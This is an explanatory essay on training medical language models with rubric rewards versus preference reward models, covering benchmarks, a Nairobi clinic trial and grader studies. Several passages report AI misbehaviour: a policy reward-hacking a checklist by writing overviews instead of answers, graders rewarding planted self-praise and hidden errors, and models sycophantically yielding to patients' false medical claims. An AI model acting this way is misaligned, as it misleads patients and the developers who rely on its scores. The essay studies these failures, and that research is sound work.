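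Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran harsher tests on models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, using multiple-choice questions that come with a medical image. On 175 questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with it and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing.

They then tested which clues the models were using. First, they replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones, which should make a question easier. GPT-5's score rose to 90.9% with the image but fell to 20% without it, so it had apparently been relying on familiar combinations of questions and options. In another test, on 40 questions, they swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though some of the new images may have been harder to read.

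GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer. Declining was arguably the best response in the whole test, but the scoring counted it as wrong. A reward for matching the stored answer letter would also count declining as wrong, and would train the model to be less cautious.

These models are more than a year old, and the questions are exam questions rather than requests for advice. Gu and colleagues also found that newer models were somewhat less brittle than older ones, so the problem isn't permanent. The tests are useful mainly as a method. A developer could take a message from the parent of the feverish two-year-old, change one fact that should alter the advice and one that shouldn't, and count how often the model responds correctly to both.

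### Fewer errors in the clinic

The best evidence from actual care comes from Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the clinician may ignore, and red for a safety concern. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but always makes the decision.

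Independent physicians then reviewed the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. The share of visits that first triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians also learned from the tool.

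Patients did not clearly recover better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and chance could explain the difference. This doesn't show that the tool failed to help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups with an average rate p, a study needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

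patients in each group. For 3.8% and 4.3%, n is about 25,000, so the study was too small even if every patient had answered the call.

The relative and absolute reductions also imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits without the tool, and treatment errors in more than half. About 96% of patients said they felt better, so most of these errors evidently did not stop people from recovering. Some errors, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic, will matter later, and a short phone call can't detect that.

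The reviewers saw only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to fill gaps could improve the record more than the care. This is especially true of history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. Several of the researchers also work for OpenAI or Penda. However, Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

Korom and colleagues also had language models judge the visits, and the models' judgments showed a larger benefit than the physicians' did. The reduction in treatment errors was 22% according to GPT-4.1's judgments and 13% according to the physicians', while the reduction in diagnostic errors was 19% according to GPT-4.1's and 16% according to the physicians'. HealthBench also uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. If model graders tend to overstate improvements like this, a developer relying on rubric scores would overestimate how much a model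 had improved.

### Which part of the training deserves the credit?

None of these results shows that rubric rewards make a model more reliable. Penda's tool used an unmodified general model with a long prompt containing local guidelines. According to TechTarget, the makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI don't publish their base models or training methods.

OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, and many of the same physicians worked on both, according to iXBT's *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health*, a Russian news report. Their feedback influenced how the product words its recommendations and when it refers people to a doctor. OpenAI hasn't said enough to show how it used that feedback. It might have trained the model on it, through rubric rewards or preferences between answers, or put it into the product's instructions. Newer models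 also usually have more training data, better reasoning and better search. The same model scored much higher inside the ChatGPT for Clinicians workspace, so a product can improve for reasons other than its reward.

Failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones; MedGemma-27B was the exception. The researchers warn against concluding that medical training doesn't work, because the models also differed in size, age and overall ability. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT Health's mistakes about asthma aren't evidence against rubric rewards.

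In experiments on small open models, Gunjal and colleagues trained identical copies of one model with different rewards. They could therefore attribute differences in score to the reward, but language models rather than people did the scoring. The closest to a complete test is a study outside medicine, in which Goel and colleagues had experts compare a model's research plans from before and after rubric training.

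### The missing experiment

A medical version would train two copies of one capable base model on the same patient questions for the same number of steps. One copy would learn from a rubric reward and the other from a reward model fitted to physicians' preferences. A third, untrained copy would show whether either kind of training helped. Each training run would need to be repeated because scores vary by chance.

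Physicians from the relevant specialty would then read the answers without seeing a rubric or knowing which copy of the model wrote them. Asking which answer they prefer would again measure approval, so they should mainly record specific harms, such as a dangerous dose or a missing instruction to seek urgent care. They would need time and sources to check the answers. Some questions should cover rare emergencies, because failures there are the easiest to miss in an average score.

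This is feasible. If 4% of one copy's answers contained a dangerous error and 2% of the other's did, the formula above gives a sample size of about 1,200 answers per copy. Feng and colleagues collected 1,156 comparisons in under a week, although careful checking would take much longer than two minutes per pair.

In a second stage, members of the public would each play a patient in a scripted case, talk to one of the models, and decide whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. The researchers would score the decision rather than the reply. A long answer that mentions the danger sign near the end would then fail if readers missed the sign, however many criteria the answer met.

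Measuring health outcomes would take a trial like Penda's, with supervising clinicians and tens of thousands of patients. Such a trial would make sense only if the first two stages had found a difference worth following up.

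## Do rubric graders bring back the weaknesses of human approval?

Until someone runs that experiment, the answer has to come from narrower tests. Human raters tend to favour long, polished and confident answers that agree with the user, and they miss errors that are hard to spot. Researchers have tested some of these weaknesses under rubric training much more than others.

### Length, polish, confidence and hidden errors

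Rubric training made answers much longer in the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, but it doesn't always. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model on about 320 instruction-following prompts with criteria curated by experts. Its average answer on unseen prompts shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while its training score rose at first. Whether longer answers score higher seems to depend on the rubric.

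It is less clear that rubrics do better than preference reward models here. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) used rubrics to label pairs of answers, then trained a model on the labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer of each pair more likely. It tested the model on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares answers with those of a fixed opponent. Correcting for length and style raised the rubric-trained model's score by 2.8 points and lowered the score of a model trained with Skywork, a leading preference reward model, by 4.8. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that Skywork rewards padding.

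However, the drop in the Skywork-trained model's score isn't evidence that training with Skywork made it pad its answers. Its scores match those in an earlier experiment, where the untrained model lost 8.5 points under the same correction. The Skywork-trained model's gain over the untrained model was therefore larger after the correction (7.5 points) than before it (3.8). The rubric-trained model still had a higher corrected score than the Skywork-trained model, 57.0 against 50.3.

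Rubric graders can also reward polish, as they did with the unprompted self-praise in the emotional-support experiment. Switching to a judge of whole answers may not expose the problem. When Wang and colleagues planted a bonus for self-praise in instruction-following training, the policy's score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, where a judge scores whole answers, hardly changed (10.3 before training, 10.5 after). The same bonus did lower the Arena-Hard score of a policy trained on HealthBench, so judging whole answers can sometimes reveal the problem.

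Nobody seems to have tested whether rubric training makes models sound more certain than they should. The extra safety disclaimers in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs aren't necessarily a sign of modesty, because a parent can't tell which claim is doubtful from a disclaimer that appears on every answer. A proper test would compare how certain the answers sound with how often they are right, before and after training.

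Hidden errors are the weakness that rubric training most clearly reproduces. RLHF made people accept wrong answers more often, and something similar happens with graders. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model related to the training grader and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both judged the policy's answers against the physicians' criteria. The share of criteria that the related model accepted and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterwards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be too strict with long answers, which would explain some of the rise.

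### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with a user is sycophantic only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. A good reply agrees with the parent of the feverish two-year-old if she says that small drinks help, but not if she says that antibiotics will cure the child's virus. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a test of 3,298 messages based on this distinction.

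They also checked how much people reward agreement. In Anthropic's preference data, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries. Much of the preference for agreement was in cases where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, while people in the five-country dataset slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

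Preference training may also cause less sycophancy than people assume. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages of open models. On a test of whether a model echoes the user's stated opinions, most of the increase in two model families, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, came before preference training. That last stage added 7.2 points for Tülu 3 and nothing for SmolLM3. A developer who replaced preference training with rubrics would therefore start from a model that already had much of this sycophancy.

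Rubrics can add to sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rubrics that emphasised a value and on matching rubrics that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The effect was small even though the values were chosen to produce it, and emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The comparison also doesn't show how an ordinary medical rubric would change a model.

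Medical models sometimes give in to patients. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a test of 20 model configurations on 10 patient records, with five levels of pressure. Small models generally failed more often as the pressure rose. Large ones resisted much better, though GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 occasionally gave in. According to the literature review in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), models also comply with illogical medical requests. In a made-up example, a user says paracetamol is dangerous and asks for a leaflet recommending acetaminophen instead, although they are the same drug.

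No published study appears to have compared medical sycophancy before and after rubric training, although suitable tests exist. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient states a belief at one of five strengths and repeats it over three more turns. The test also includes control patients with no belief, to measure how often a model changes its diagnosis anyway. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) separates models that accept a false claim in the opening question from those that answer correctly and then back down. *MedPRESS* (2026) measures how long a model resists repeated pressure, with and without an instruction to do so.

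Rubric rewards could either discourage or encourage giving in to the user. A physician's criterion that awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections directly rewards a correction. But under a criterion such as "acknowledges the parent's concerns", a generous grader might reward giving in. If the reward covers only one reply, the policy is not trained to hold its position against a second or third objection.

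A before-and-after test would also have to separate a model's resistance to objections from its confidence in its answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the rate of changed answers depends on both how far a claim moves a model and how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 60% before training and 95% after, and a patient's objection lowers its log-odds by 1 both times. The probability falls to 36% before training and 87% after. Training would appear to have removed the sycophancy, even though the objection lowered the log-odds by the same amount.

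### Rubrics against preference reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, made the best-known direct comparison. They wrote checklists for 130,000 user instructions and had Qwen2.5-72B score a smaller model's answers on each item, aided by small programs for items that code could check. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on the higher- and lower-scoring answers. For comparison, they chose the better answers using Skywork, ArmoRM (another preference reward model), or the same Qwen2.5-72B grader without a checklist.

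| Source of the training preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first two tests count how many of the user's requirements an answer meets. The other two measure how often a model judge prefers the answer to another model's. The checklist did better on the tests that resemble checklists, and Skywork did better on the tests of overall preference, so the paper's title is overstated. The comparison with the same grader is more impressive, because giving that grader a checklist improved the trained model on all four tests, including the two that use no checklist.

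In early runs, the policy also showed signs of reward hacking, sometimes writing an overview of the requested answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues then added a general requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly without unnecessary material, so even these checklists needed a criterion close to overall quality.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues later tested the released checklist model. It gained 5.5 points on InFoBench, close to the 6.0 in the original paper. But on IFBench, a newer test of instruction following, it scored 28.2, the same as the untrained model.

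The closest comparison for health questions is *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical questions. The preference reward models were trained on pairs of answers that GPT-4.1 had compared. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, and in some runs it refined them by looking for what distinguished two strong answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to that of Qwen3-8B, a finished version of that base model.

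| Training reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.8% | 17.2 |
| Reward model, pairs of the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 30.4 |
| Reward model, pairs from a stronger model added | 30.7% | 30.3 |
| Rubrics from the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Rubrics refined with one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Rubrics refined with four varied pairs of strong answers | 34.4% | 35.1 |

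A rubric written from the question alone did no better than a preference reward model. The gain came from refining the rubric. In one example, two answers about a blood clot behind the eye each scored 18 out of 20. After GPT-4.1 added several criteria, including one requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

Zhang and colleagues explain why such ties matter. If the proxy reward ranks answers from 0 to 1 and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the trained policy weights an answer at rank u in proportion to exp(u/β). With β = 0.1, the top-ranked answers get about 150 times as much weight as those in the middle, so scoring mistakes among the best answers cause most of the harm. Their best rubrics still agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on fewer than half of the pairs of strong answers, counting ties as disagreements.

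The two sides of this comparison differed in more than their use of rubrics or preferences. GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics, while the reward model had only 8 billion parameters, and the best rubrics drew on answers from 16 leading models. The preferences came from GPT-4.1, so the experiment doesn't compare rubrics with human approval.

Liu and colleagues' own method gives a smaller advantage. Training with their rubric-based reward model raised a model's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.5 for ArmoRM and 22.7 for a reward model that reasons before judging. The 1.1-point lead over the reasoning model is no larger than the difference between two apparently identical runs by Gunjal and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also built their medical training pairs by having Skywork and another preference reward model rank the answers, so their medical rubrics describe what those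 models ranked highly.

Work from 2026 supports rubrics as a training reward but not as a general replacement. In *AMARIS* (2026), a policy trained with a grader that saw a reference answer and gave one overall score did 2.0 points worse on HealthBench than one trained with the same grader using a rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, an overall rating from a grader that could read the rubric beat separate verdicts on each criterion. Giving the grader the criteria seems to help more than having it score each one separately.

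*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that Skywork still picked the better answer more often than rubric graders, averaging 90.3 over three benchmarks against 87.2 for the best rubrics. Rubrics were clearly better on precise instructions but much worse on safety, as Viswanathan and colleagues had also found. Safety there mostly means refusing harmful requests rather than giving safe medical advice. Language models or programs scored the trained policies in all of these comparisons, and no physician compared a rubric-trained policy with a preference-trained one.

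### A check, or approval in another form?

Defenders of rubrics can point out that people can read a criterion, dispute it and correct it. If a rubric recommends aspirin for a child with chickenpox, a paediatrician can find the line and delete it, which nobody can do with the weights of a reward model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a developer can work out which answer wins from the verdicts on the criteria, but can't recover the verdicts from the winner alone.

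They also argue that a specific question is easier to judge. Motwani and colleagues formalize this. Suppose Δ is answer A's lead over answer B on one criterion, and a grader asked only about that criterion follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it picks A more often the larger Δ is. If the grader compares the whole answers instead, Δ affects its choice only in proportion to α, the criterion's share of overall quality, and every other difference between the answers affects the choice too. When Δ is small, the overall comparison gives at most about α² as much information about Δ, which is a hundredth if there are ten equally important criteria.

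The argument depends on the grader being equally sensitive in both cases and on the criteria being the right ones. The criteria matter a great deal in practice. The judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* scored 87.0 without a rubric and only 78.5 with rubrics it wrote itself. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adding rubrics raised a commercial judge's average on general benchmarks from 64.9 to 71.3 but lowered its score on pairs of HealthBench answers from 73.5 to 69.9.

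Critics reply that rubric grading still depends on approval, because experts' approval determines which criteria go on the list and a model's approval determines whether an answer meets them. Some developers explicitly use approval to choose the criteria. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a model that writes rubrics receives a reward of about +1 if its rubric gives the human-preferred answer the higher score and −1 if it doesn't. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge to reproduce preferences. If people preferred an answer because it was long, a rubric that required "a thorough explanation" would receive the full reward. A reader could understand that criterion without being able to tell that it came from a bias towards length.

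The second step also leaves a lot of room for judgement. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test of 18 graders on the harder half of disputed criteria. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. Rubrics also have a theoretical limit. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a proof that any fixed, finite set of criteria completely misses some possible true reward. The survey uses this proof to argue against single scores, but it applies equally to rubrics.

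Both sides are describing real criteria. "Tells the parent to seek urgent care if the child is hard to wake" is close to a check, because a grader can determine from the text whether the advice is there and from medical evidence whether it is right. "Responds with empathy" still depends on whether the grader approves of the response. The critics have a stronger case against automatically written rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has roughly 150,000 criteria, and a physician who spent 30 seconds on each would need 1,250 hours. Errors that anyone could correct will usually remain in criteria that nobody reads.

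### Observations that would separate the two views

Researchers could test the disagreement by changing one part of the process and training again.

| Change | If criteria mostly work as checks | If they mostly carry approval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one medically wrong criterion | That piece of advice changes and little else does | The advice hardly changes, because the grader's taste still rewards it |
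| Use a different accurate grader | The policies give similar advice | The policies differ in the ways the graders' tastes differ |
| Use rubrics from another group of physicians | The policies agree wherever the medicine is settled | Each policy picks up its authors' habits |
| Have patients insist on false claims | The rubric-trained copy gives in less often than a preference-trained one | Both give in about equally often |

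In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and science rubrics with five different graders, and the resulting scores varied substantially. This fits the critics' view, but the scores would also vary if graders misread answers. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to sort the criteria beforehand into those that evidence can settle and those that are matters of taste, then see which group the trained models differed on.

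The test with false claims would probably be the most informative. Good advice is usually popular, so most comparisons can't show whether a reward tracks correctness or approval. When a parent insists on antibiotics for a virus, the correct advice differs from the advice the parent would approve of. The researchers should include some false claims that the training criteria address and some that they don't. If the rubric-trained copy resisted only the claims its criteria addressed, the criteria would be preventing errors, but only those that someone had thought to write down.
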